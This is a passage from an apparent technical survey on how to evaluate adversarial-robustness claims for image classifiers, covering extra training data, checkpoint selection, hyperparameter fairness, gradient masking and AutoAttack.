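The amount of data required depends on the kind of data, so the proof does not show how much CIFAR-10 requires. In a second example, every number is +1 or −1, so a classifier can undo the attack by rounding, and a single training example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, was easier to defend.

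Their experiments with photographs support the idea. They trained networks on growing portions of SVHN, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network under attack correctly classified almost every training image but only 47% of the test images.

### Half a million more photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from Tiny Images. Most of that collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they had to pick out suitable images first.

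They trained a network to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. The training examples for the eleventh class were a million random Tiny Images whose search terms did not occur in CIFAR-10. They removed every Tiny Image that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image before applying the network to the remaining 65.8 million. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 images that the network classified most confidently. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer were mislabeled.

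Another network, given ordinary training on CIFAR-10's training set alone, then labeled the new images. Its clean accuracy was 96.0%. Carmon and colleagues kept these labels fixed and trained the final model with a version of TRADES, filling half of every batch with original images and half with new ones.

The paper reported a gain of seven points because its final model scored 62.5% under the strongest attack tried, against 55.4% for the published TRADES model. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline, and using the paper's other runs as baselines gives different gains.

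| Baseline without added images | Robust accuracy | Gain from the 500,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Published TRADES model, slightly larger network | 55.4% | 7.1 points |
| Same network as the final model, TRADES settings, stopped at its best point | 54.1% | 8.4 points |
| Same network as the final model, Carmon and colleagues' settings | 50.8% | 11.7 points |

The middle row is the fairest estimate of how much the extra images contributed. The last row overstates their contribution because its settings suited the larger training set and let the baseline overfit. Carmon and colleagues chose the most cautious comparison, but another paper could have reported a gain of almost twelve points from the same experiments.

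They also checked whether altering the original images could replace adding new ones. The model reached 51.2% with Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, and 47.4% with AutoAugment, a collection of automatically chosen alterations. The number of new images mattered more, with 100,000 giving roughly half the benefit of 500,000.

SVHN allowed a cleaner test because its 531,131 extra digits come with correct labels. Carmon and colleagues trained one model on the standard training set, a second on that set plus the extra digits as labeled by a network, and a third on the same images with the extra digits' true labels. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

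| SVHN training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training set | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| With additional digits, labels from a network | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| With additional digits, true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images raised the score by 10.7 points, and their true labels added another 0.4. A new SVHN defence that trains on the extra digits, even without their labels, could therefore beat an older one by ten points with no better method.

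### Synthetic images

Since 2021, diffusion models have largely replaced Tiny Images as the source of added data. Researchers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to training images and training a network to remove it. The network can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Researchers can choose the class before generating an image or label the finished image with a classifier.

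RobustBench lists a model as using no extra data even if it trained on synthetic images. The usual justification is that the image generator learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so no other photographs were involved. But a table filtered for models without extra data still includes one trained on 300 million added images next to one trained on only the original 50,000.

The quality of the images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality with the FID, which the previous section used on SVHN to measure the distance between two sets of images. One generator had an FID of 35.54 when it removed the noise in 5 steps and 1.82 when it used 20. The scores of two WideResNet-28-10 models on RobustBench suggest that better images improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained theirs on 100 million synthetic images and scored 63.38%, while Wang, Pang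 and colleagues trained theirs on 20 million from a newer generator and scored 67.31%. Their training methods also differed, so the generator may not explain the whole four-point gap, but a fair comparison needs a more specific description than "millions of synthetic images".

Synthetic images can even replace the original training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model on 300 million synthetic images and no CIFAR-10 photographs, and it still reached 71.7%. The image generators were themselves trained on CIFAR-10, so the photographs influenced the model indirectly.

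### Splitting a gain into its parts

The best robust accuracy rose from 59.53% (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) to 70.69% (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a gain of 11.16 points. RobustBench contains enough intermediate models to estimate roughly how much of this gain came from the method, network size and data.

| Step | Robust accuracy | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, real images | 59.53% | | |
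| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WideResNet-28-10, real images | 62.76% | 3.23 points | method |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WideResNet-70-16, real images | 65.87% | 3.11 points | network size |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 4.82 points | data |

By this estimate, the method accounts for less than a third of the gain. The second step is the most reliable because both models come from the same paper. The first step may partly reflect a difference in the extra images. The last step compares papers published three years apart, so some of its 4.82 points probably come from the method.

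The estimate for data barely changes when the steps are taken in another order, which is a partial check. With the small network, moving from Gowal and colleagues' real images to 20 million synthetic ones raises the score by 4.55 points, from 62.76% to 67.31%. The larger network and another 30 million images then add 3.38 points.

The added training images, which all these models used, matter more. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 paper, the same large network scored 57.14% without them and 65.87% with them, a difference of 8.73 points. The added images also appear to make increasing network size more useful. Without them, going from WideResNet-34-20 to the deeper WideResNet-70-16 gained only 0.32 points in that paper, although the smaller network was already large.

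Models that match in both data and network differ much less. RobustBench lists three methods from 2021 and 2022 that trained WideResNet-28-10 on a million synthetic images, scoring 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) used a new loss function with the same network and 20 million images, and reached 67.73%, 0.42 points above Wang, Pang and colleagues. With 50 million images, the redesigned layers of Peng and colleagues gained 0.38 points. These small differences are better estimates of what a new method adds than the gap between two record scores, if they are larger than chance variation.

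Someone who proposes a new defence can separate the effect of the method from that of the data much more cleanly by training two more models, one with the old method on the new data and one with the new method on the old data. Suppose the old method scores 60% when trained on the old data and the new method scores 66% when trained on the new data. If the old method reaches 65% when trained on the new data, the new method adds about one point with that data. The remaining model shows whether it adds the same amount with the old data. All four models should use the same network and the same amount of training computation.

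### Equal computation

Computation needs matching separately, because a fixed amount of it can buy either a larger network or more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the cost of adversarial training as

$$C \approx 7822 \, N D,$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of images shown during training, counting repeats. A network with a third of the parameters can see three times as many images for the same cost.

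To find the best balance, they trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the test loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. For images from their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 7.53, β = 0.23 and E = 0.56.

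Training a network with 267 million parameters on 100 million images takes the same compute as training one with 79 million parameters on 338 million images. The smaller network raises the first term by 0.022, but the additional images lower the second by 0.027, so the predicted loss falls by 0.005. This is an accuracy gain of about 0.4 points under Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion from loss to accuracy.

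The model of Wang, Pang and colleagues has 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same computation and essentially the same training method, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. It was also possible to match the older model's robustness with 20% less computation. The older model's network was too large for the amount of data it saw.

The gain of 0.90 points is larger than the formula's 0.4, but the two calculations are not identical, and the real comparison involved only one model on each side. Although adversarial training took equal computation for both models, the smaller network used 300 million distinct synthetic images from three generators, compared with 50 million for the older model. The count of operations also leaves out the computation needed to generate the images. The comparison supports a better division of computation between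 network size and data, and a paper with a new loss function or network design could have gained as much by making the same change unnoticed.

### Whether test images can leak in

Added data can also raise a score by including information about the test images. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test images had close copies in the added data, and the model scored as well on those 100 as on its training images, about 50 points higher than on the other test images. Its overall score would then be half a point too high. The real effect would probably be smaller.

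Carmon and colleagues guarded against such copies by comparing pixel values. They squared the differences between two pictures at all 3,072 values, summed the squares and took the square root. They removed any Tiny Image for which the result was below 2,000 levels, which corresponds to a typical difference of 36 levels per value. The filter removed about 13.5 million pictures, or 17% of the collection. The similar clean-up mentioned in the previous section removed only 24,000.

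Most of the 13.5 million images were probably not copies, since two different photographs of a small airplane against a pale sky can easily fall below the threshold. The filter may also have missed some real copies, because shifting a detailed picture sideways by a pixel or two can push it above the threshold. Searching by content, as Barz and Denzler did within CIFAR-10, would be a useful second check.

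Carmon and colleagues did use test images elsewhere in their procedure. The network that selected the Tiny Images to add got worse towards the end of its training, so they used an earlier checkpoint, chosen partly for its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This probably had only a tiny effect on the final score, since it only influenced which images they added. They could have avoided using the test set by holding back some training images.

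For synthetic data, the main thing to check is the generator's training set. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images can reproduce a test image only if those images already include a near-duplicate of it. If the generator was trained on web photographs, they might include the test images themselves.

Choosing between generators can also leak information about the test set. Suppose researchers train a model on images from each of seven equally good generators and keep the one with the highest test score. If chance moves each score independently by about 0.2 points, the winning score will be about 0.27 points too high on average. Bartoldson and colleagues had seven versions of their synthetic data and measured test losses with all of them. However, they built their final training sets from the three versions with the lowest FID, which can be calculated without test images if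 the training images serve as the reference.

Pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. Some robust models start from a network already trained on another dataset. Carmon and colleagues considered a model pretrained on ImageNet less directly comparable with theirs because it used different external data. A broad collection of web images may also contain the full-size originals of CIFAR-10's test photographs, which came from web searches. An exact search for the test files would miss these originals, so finding them requires shrinking the pretraining images to 32 by 32 pixels and comparing them by content. Outsiders cannot do this when the pretraining data is private, and the safest test is then on photographs newer than that data.

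## Check how the settings and the final checkpoint were chosen

Even within a single paper, researchers have several chances to let test scores decide which model they report. They may save a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training images) and then have to pick one. They also have to choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and any constants the new method introduces. If they train the same model from several random seeds, they can report the average or the luckiest run.

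The choice of checkpoint can change robust accuracy by eight points in adversarial training, but it matters little in ordinary training, where test performance usually keeps improving slowly until the end.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. After each epoch they attacked the test images with ten-step PGD and measured robust error, the percentage that the model got wrong. Robust error dropped just after the first cut, reached its lowest point soon afterwards and then rose, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN.

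| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest robust test error | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| Final robust test error (average of last five epochs) | 51.4% | 45.6% |
| Rise | 8.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Clean test error at the best checkpoint | 13.9% | 10.2% |
| Clean test error at the end | 13.4% | 10.0% |

The CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Its clean accuracy improved slightly over the same epochs, so anyone monitoring only clean images or the training loss would have seen no reason to stop. On SVHN, robust error began to rise before the first learning-rate cut. Rice and colleagues attribute this to a lower starting learning rate.

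Four schedules that lowered the learning rate more smoothly all led to robust overfitting, and the best checkpoint under each was worse than the best one under the abrupt cut. A network twice as wide did better throughout, but its robust accuracy still fell from 58.2% to 51.2%.

### Picking the checkpoint without test images

Early stopping addresses this by keeping a checkpoint from before the decline. If researchers choose that checkpoint by testing all 200 on the test set, they report the highest of 200 scores on the same images, and that score is high partly because of luck.

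Rice and colleagues measured how much choosing a checkpoint on test images inflates the score. They held back 1,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, trained a smaller network (ResNet-18) on the rest, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the attacked validation images. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set. The checkpoint with the best test score reached 53.3%, a difference of 0.2 points, or 20 images.

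That figure comes from one run, and another could easily give 0.1 or 0.4. A small effect is plausible because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and mostly get the same images right. Comparing the best checkpoint of one method with the final checkpoint of another is a much more serious mistake. It can produce an eight-point gain between identical methods.

### Whether early stopping explains later gains

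Rice and colleagues argued that this kind of comparison had distorted reported gains. They reported that plain PGD training with early stopping matched the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements". Their main example was TRADES, whose published code stops training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

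Under the same ten-step attack, the published TRADES model scored 55.0%. Plain PGD training scored 48.6% at the end of training and 56.8% at its best checkpoint. TRADES is 6.4 points better or 1.8 points worse than plain PGD training, depending on which PGD checkpoint is used for the comparison.

A later evaluation supports this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested published CIFAR-10 models with the same procedure and measured 53.52% for the early-stopped model from Rice's group and 52.68% for TRADES. They do not give the two models' network sizes, and a larger network could easily account for the 0.84-point difference.

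Early stopping also compared well with other remedies for overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried a penalty on large weights, Cutout, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. With Cutout, the model lost only about two points after its peak, finishing at 51.2%, but the peak was 53.3%, the same as without Cutout. Mixup peaked at 53.7%.

The one clear exception was adding 500,000 photographs from Carmon and colleagues, which raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%. Robust accuracy in that run varied by nearly ten points from epoch to epoch, even late in training. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so most of that variation came from real changes in the model, and it should be possible to identify the good epochs with a validation set.

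The gain from extra data therefore survives early stopping. So does the gain from TRADES, once both methods train with the same settings.

### Weight decay and other routine settings

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES group and Rice's group had used different weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting. The TRADES group used 0.0002 and Rice's group used 0.0005. Early stopping could not explain how plain PGD training had overtaken TRADES, because TRADES had also been stopped early.

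They trained both methods with both values, using the same network (WideResNet-34-10). In each run they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD, then tested it with AutoAttack.

| Robust accuracy | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |
| Lead of TRADES | 2.22 points | 1.64 points |

With equal weight decay, TRADES is better than PGD training by about two points. If TRADES keeps a weight decay of 0.0002 and PGD training uses 0.0005, TRADES is worse by 1.25 points. If the values are swapped, it is better by 5.11 points. Rice's group was right that a poorly trained baseline had exaggerated the benefit of TRADES, but early stopping alone does not eliminate the difference between the two methods.

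Such mismatches were common. Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found that nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and only two of the methods stopped training early.

They also changed settings one at a time, starting from plain PGD training. The table includes the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), label smoothing (training the model to be somewhat less than fully confident in the correct label) and the activation function (a simple curve applied to the numbers inside the network).

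| Change | Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46.43% to 52.19% | 85.87% to 86.07% |
| Optimizer from Adam to SGD with momentum | ResNet-18 | 44.04% to 48.51% | 83.20% to 82.52% |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% to 53.00% | 86.07% to 86.09% |
| Activation from ReLU to Softplus | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% to 52.70% | 86.07% to 86.60% |

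For comparison, the redesigned layers and the new loss function in the previous section gained 0.38 and 0.42 points over models with matching data. Label smoothing alone makes about twice that difference, and weight decay about fourteen times. Clean accuracy barely changes in the weight decay row, so someone who tuned on clean images would not have noticed a difference of almost six points in robust accuracy.

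Other networks can be just as sensitive to weight decay. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 54.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a weight decay of 0.0005 and 49.69% with 0.0004. That is a steeper drop than Pang's group found, though some of it may be variation between runs.

The smaller differences in the table deserve some caution too. Pang and colleagues report the best test accuracy for each weight decay value, so test images probably helped pick the checkpoints. Judging by the 0.2 points that Rice's group measured, choosing checkpoints this way can't explain a difference of several points, but it could distort one of half a point. Pang and colleagues themselves recommend tuning on validation sets.

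Copying one paper's settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair, because a shared value can suit one method better than another. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gained 3.47 points for plain PGD training, 2.89 for TRADES and only 1.07 for FastAT, which uses less compute and attacks each training image in a single step. Each method should therefore get the same amount of tuning.

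### A procedure for choosing the model

Researchers should set the validation images aside before training starts. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) split CIFAR-10 into 45,000 training and 5,000 validation images, a sensible division when there are many settings to compare. A robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points when measured on 5,000 images and about 1.6 points on 1,000. A 1,000-image set is enough to detect an eight-point drop between checkpoints, but not to reliably compare settings that differ by half a point.

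Researchers must also keep the validation images out of every other part of training. They should train any image generator without these images and remove near-duplicates of them from the training data. Any near-duplicates that remain bias the selection towards late checkpoints, because the model keeps improving on the matching validation images after its robustness to new images has started to fall.

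A fair comparison also gives the new method and the baseline the same tuning budget. As with the seven image generators in the previous section, picking the best of several equally good models inflates the score. If the new method is only as good as the baseline and scores again vary by about 0.2 points, the best test score from 12 settings will be about 0.33 points too high on average. The score of a baseline run only once isn't inflated this way, so the new method would appear to gain nearly as much as the 0.38 points from the redesigned layers.

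Giving both methods 12 trials removes this advantage if the trials cover comparable ranges. The baseline's search should also include ordinary settings, such as weight decay and learning rate. Rice and colleagues raised the best score of plain PGD training from 53.3% to 54.0% by changing only the learning rate used after the first cut. They chose that value by its test score, but the gain is still a rough guide to how much tuning may improve a baseline.

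After choosing a setting on the validation images, researchers should retrain both it and the tuned baseline from several new seeds and report every run. The best run in the search came out ahead partly by luck, so its score should not count as one of the repeats. Readers should also check what a "±" refers to. In Rice's results it is the spread over the last five epochs of training, which does not measure how much a second run would differ.

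Finally, a paper should report the best and final checkpoints for both methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this on CIFAR-10, using a held-out validation set to find the best one. For its own method, BETA-AT, the two checkpoints perform similarly. A method like that saves the trouble of finding the right epoch, but it improves robustness only if it scores higher than the baseline's best checkpoint.

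### Three papers from 2026

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) follows much of this procedure. It studies fast adversarial training with one-step attacks, in which a model sometimes loses nearly all its robustness within an epoch. Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights and resets the model to it whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops too far. At the end, the algorithm outputs the "weights selected by best validation PGD-10". Validation images therefore affect both the training and the final choice of weights, which is legitimate as long as the reported score comes from other images.

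Pan reports a CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of 50.45% ± 0.20 over four seeds. Repeats are essential here because half of the runs without the remedy collapsed. A remedy that did nothing would have had a 50% chance of looking successful in a single run, but only a 6% chance of avoiding collapse in all four.

The comparison with other methods is weaker. Pan took the baseline scores from a published benchmark and states that "nothing is retrained for comparison". The benchmark's common protocol prevents the most obvious mismatches in settings, but Pan adjusted the new method's constants for each dataset, and it is unclear whether the older methods had comparable tuning. Unequal tuning could affect the lead of 0.51 points over the best fast method on CIFAR-100, even though the ± is only 0.04.

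Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 to existing networks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, A3 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. They report training all models for 100 epochs and cutting the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, but mention no validation images, no rule for choosing a checkpoint and no repeated seeds.

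The baseline is suspiciously low. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% robust accuracy with plain PGD training of a ResNet-18, using the same weight decay, batch size and starting learning rate. That is 1.23 points above the A3 model, although clean accuracy was about two points lower (82.52% against 84.37%). One would expect a baseline with high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy if Gonçalves and colleagues used the final checkpoint, 25 epochs after the first learning-rate cut. In that case, A3 may mostly be reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping alone would also do. Reporting the best validation checkpoint with and without A3 would show whether A3 adds anything beyond early stopping.

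Tuning on test images is a smaller worry here. Gonçalves and colleagues compared eight formulas for the module, and the best score, 47.28%, is also their headline result, so they probably chose the formula by its test score. But the other seven scored between 46.13% and 46.88%, all well above the baseline, so choosing the best one this way might explain a few tenths of a point but not the three-point gain.

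Wang added a new final layer to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted exactly one epoch, so there was no series of checkpoints to choose from. Wang still had to choose the length of training and the learning rate, and the paper mentions neither validation images nor repeated seeds. Wang concedes that the risk of overfitting makes it "challenging to determine the optimal fine-tuning settings". The comparison also lacks a control, because the original model received no further training. Training the original final layer for one more epoch, with the same loss function and learning rate, would show how much of the 2.3-point gain comes from the new design.

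## Check that the attack was strong enough

A model's measured robust accuracy can rise because the model has become harder to fool or because the attack works less well against it. For an old model A and a new model B, let R be the true robust accuracy, m the share of images on which the attack missed an existing adversarial example, and R̂ = R + m the measured score. Then

$$\hat R_B - \hat R_A = (R_B - R_A) + (m_B - m_A).$$

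The second bracket is a false gain. If the attack misses the same number of images on both models, the bracket is zero, and even a rather weak attack gives a fair comparison. The comparison becomes unfair when a new defence interferes with the attack.

Adversarial interpolation training, a defence from 2019, shows how large a false gain can be. Its paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 21.7 points above the 47.04% reported for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked both models with AutoAttack and measured 36.45% and 44.04%, which put adversarial interpolation training 7.6 points behind.

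Some methods can also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 test images. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For models that were not trained for such proofs, the provable bound is often far too low to be useful, so attacks are the only practical measure.

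### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence makes the gradient useless to attacks such as PGD without removing the adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of defence that cause it:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. If a model first rounds every pixel value to a few coarse levels, a tiny change to the image usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero.
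- Others are random. If a model shifts or crops the image differently each time, each gradient describes a slightly different model.
- Others run the image through a network many times, feeding each output back in. The gradient has to pass through all of these rounds and may shrink to almost nothing or become enormous.

Attackers can get around all three. For a step like rounding, they can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to get the model's output but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the step. For a random defence, they can average the gradient over many runs. These attacks are adaptive because the attacker has to study the defence before choosing one.

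### Three rounds of broken defences

The first large re-evaluation was of detectors, which try to recognise attacked images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They tried attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its type, and attackers who knew it completely.

Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognise attacked images. On CIFAR-10, even when the attacker was unaware of them, they could catch 70% of attacked images only by also rejecting 40% of clean ones. To test an attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner combined one of these detectors with its classifier into a single function with an extra class for "adversarial". They then used an ordinary attack on this function to look for images that got a wrong label and also passed the detector. On CIFAR-10,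 this attack needed less than 5% more distortion than one on the unprotected classifier. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The next round covered defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of them and circumvented seven, using techniques matched to the three kinds of gradient masking.

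By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results. The attack budgets differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

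| Defence | Claimed | Corrected | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | removed steps that made the gradient unstable, then aimed at several wrong classes |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | took larger and more numerous steps, then added a different attack |
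| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | averaged the gradient over the defence's random choices |

Most of the robustness claimed for ensemble diversity came from stopping the attack too soon. This defense trains several networks to disagree with each other and combines their predictions. Its inventors ran PGD from the original image for 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack then fooled the model on every remaining image.

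Mixup inference blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the model's predictions over the blends. An adversarially trained model scored 42.5% without it. A stronger attack reduced the apparent gain from mixup inference from 14.5 points to 1.4.

Tramèr and colleagues chose these defences for variety, not at random, so their success against all thirteen is little evidence about small variations on adversarial training. But it is strong evidence that an unusual defence needs an outside evaluation, even if its inventors have already tried to attack it. The problem has continued in newer kinds of network, such as spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses. These pulses have no ordinary gradient, so attackers use an approximation. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* improves that approximation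 and concludes that earlier work had greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

### Signs of a failed attack

A paper's own results sometimes show that an attack failed. With no limit on the changes, an attacker can replace any image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which concerns classifiers for voting ballots, reports that one iterative attack still left a network with 16% accuracy when every pixel could take any value. The attack had failed, so its results under tighter limits were unreliable too.

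A similar check uses a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square. A model gives that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this budget, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a clear sign of gradient masking.

Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has the weights and gradients. The white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so if it does worse, the gradients are misleading.

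*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies several such checks to its own method. It reports that multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, that accuracy falls almost to zero as the budget grows, and that a brute-force search finds no higher loss than a gradient-based attack does. If a check fails, the defence needs to be tested with a better attack. Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because an attack can pass and still miss many adversarial examples.

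### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid the most common mistakes without any tuning. It runs four attacks in order, and each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

The first attack is Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16 levels on CIFAR-10, and checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 out of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each cut, it continues from the best image so far. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six versions of PGD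 on 32 of 43 models.

The second attack is also Auto-PGD, but with a loss that a model's confidence cannot disable. Suppose a network's raw scores for an image are 12 for the correct class "cat", 9 for "dog", 6 for "deer" and far less for the others. These correspond to a cat probability of about 95%. If the network multiplied all its scores by 100, it would classify every image exactly as before, but the cat probability would be so close to 1 that a computer would round it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss would then be zero. Croce and Hein instead used the difference of logits ratio,

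$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z<sub>y</sub> is the score of the correct class and z<sub>(1)</sub> and z<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 6) = −0.5, with or without the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one particular wrong class and tries nine of them, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

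The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It also targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The last is Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the ones that help. It gets 5,000 tries per image and uses no gradient, so gradient masking cannot directly affect it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes adding a gradient-free attack as the standard remedy for gradient masking.

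The table shows robust accuracy under each attack when that attack is run alone on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Max-Mahalanobis training is a defence that changes the training loss.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
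| Max-Mahalanobis training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Each of the four attacks does badly on at least one of these models. The cross-entropy attack leaves 89.48% accuracy on a model that the DLR version breaks completely. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all model, so accuracy stays at its clean value of 79.28%.

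Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models in this way. AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for all but one of them, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. For the remaining model, the original paper's score was 0.03 points lower, after an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Later attacks also lower AutoAttack scores very little on ordinary adversarially trained models. RobustBench includes eleven models from the groups of Gowal and Rebuffi, who ran their own evaluation with AutoAttack plus a further targeted attack. Their scores were 0.01 to 0.13 points lower. On CIFAR-100, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the score of RobustBench's leading model from 42.67% under AutoAttack to 42.66%. Judging by current attacks, missed adversarial examples are therefore unlikely to explain a gain of several points between two such models, though differences of a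 tenth of a point are less reliable.

### RobustBench's rules

Because AutoAttack is not equally reliable on every kind of model, Croce and colleagues restrict what may enter their leaderboard. They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- models with a random component, whose answer for the same image can vary from run to run;
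- models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, which makes the gradient very expensive or difficult to compute.

A defence that breaks one of these rules may still be robust. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules could bias the leaderboard and say they would relax them if a reliable standard test became available. Until then, an excluded defence needs an adaptive evaluation, and readers should give little weight to an AutoAttack score alone.

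New entries must also include a public paper and the trained model, which the maintainers attack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model they haven't received, but they mark its score as unverified.

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images on CIFAR-10) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The leaderboard then marks the score as potentially unreliable. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from any accepted evaluation. Readers should use this column, because a successful attack is valid even if it isn't in the standard set.

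### From 52.4% to 7.40%

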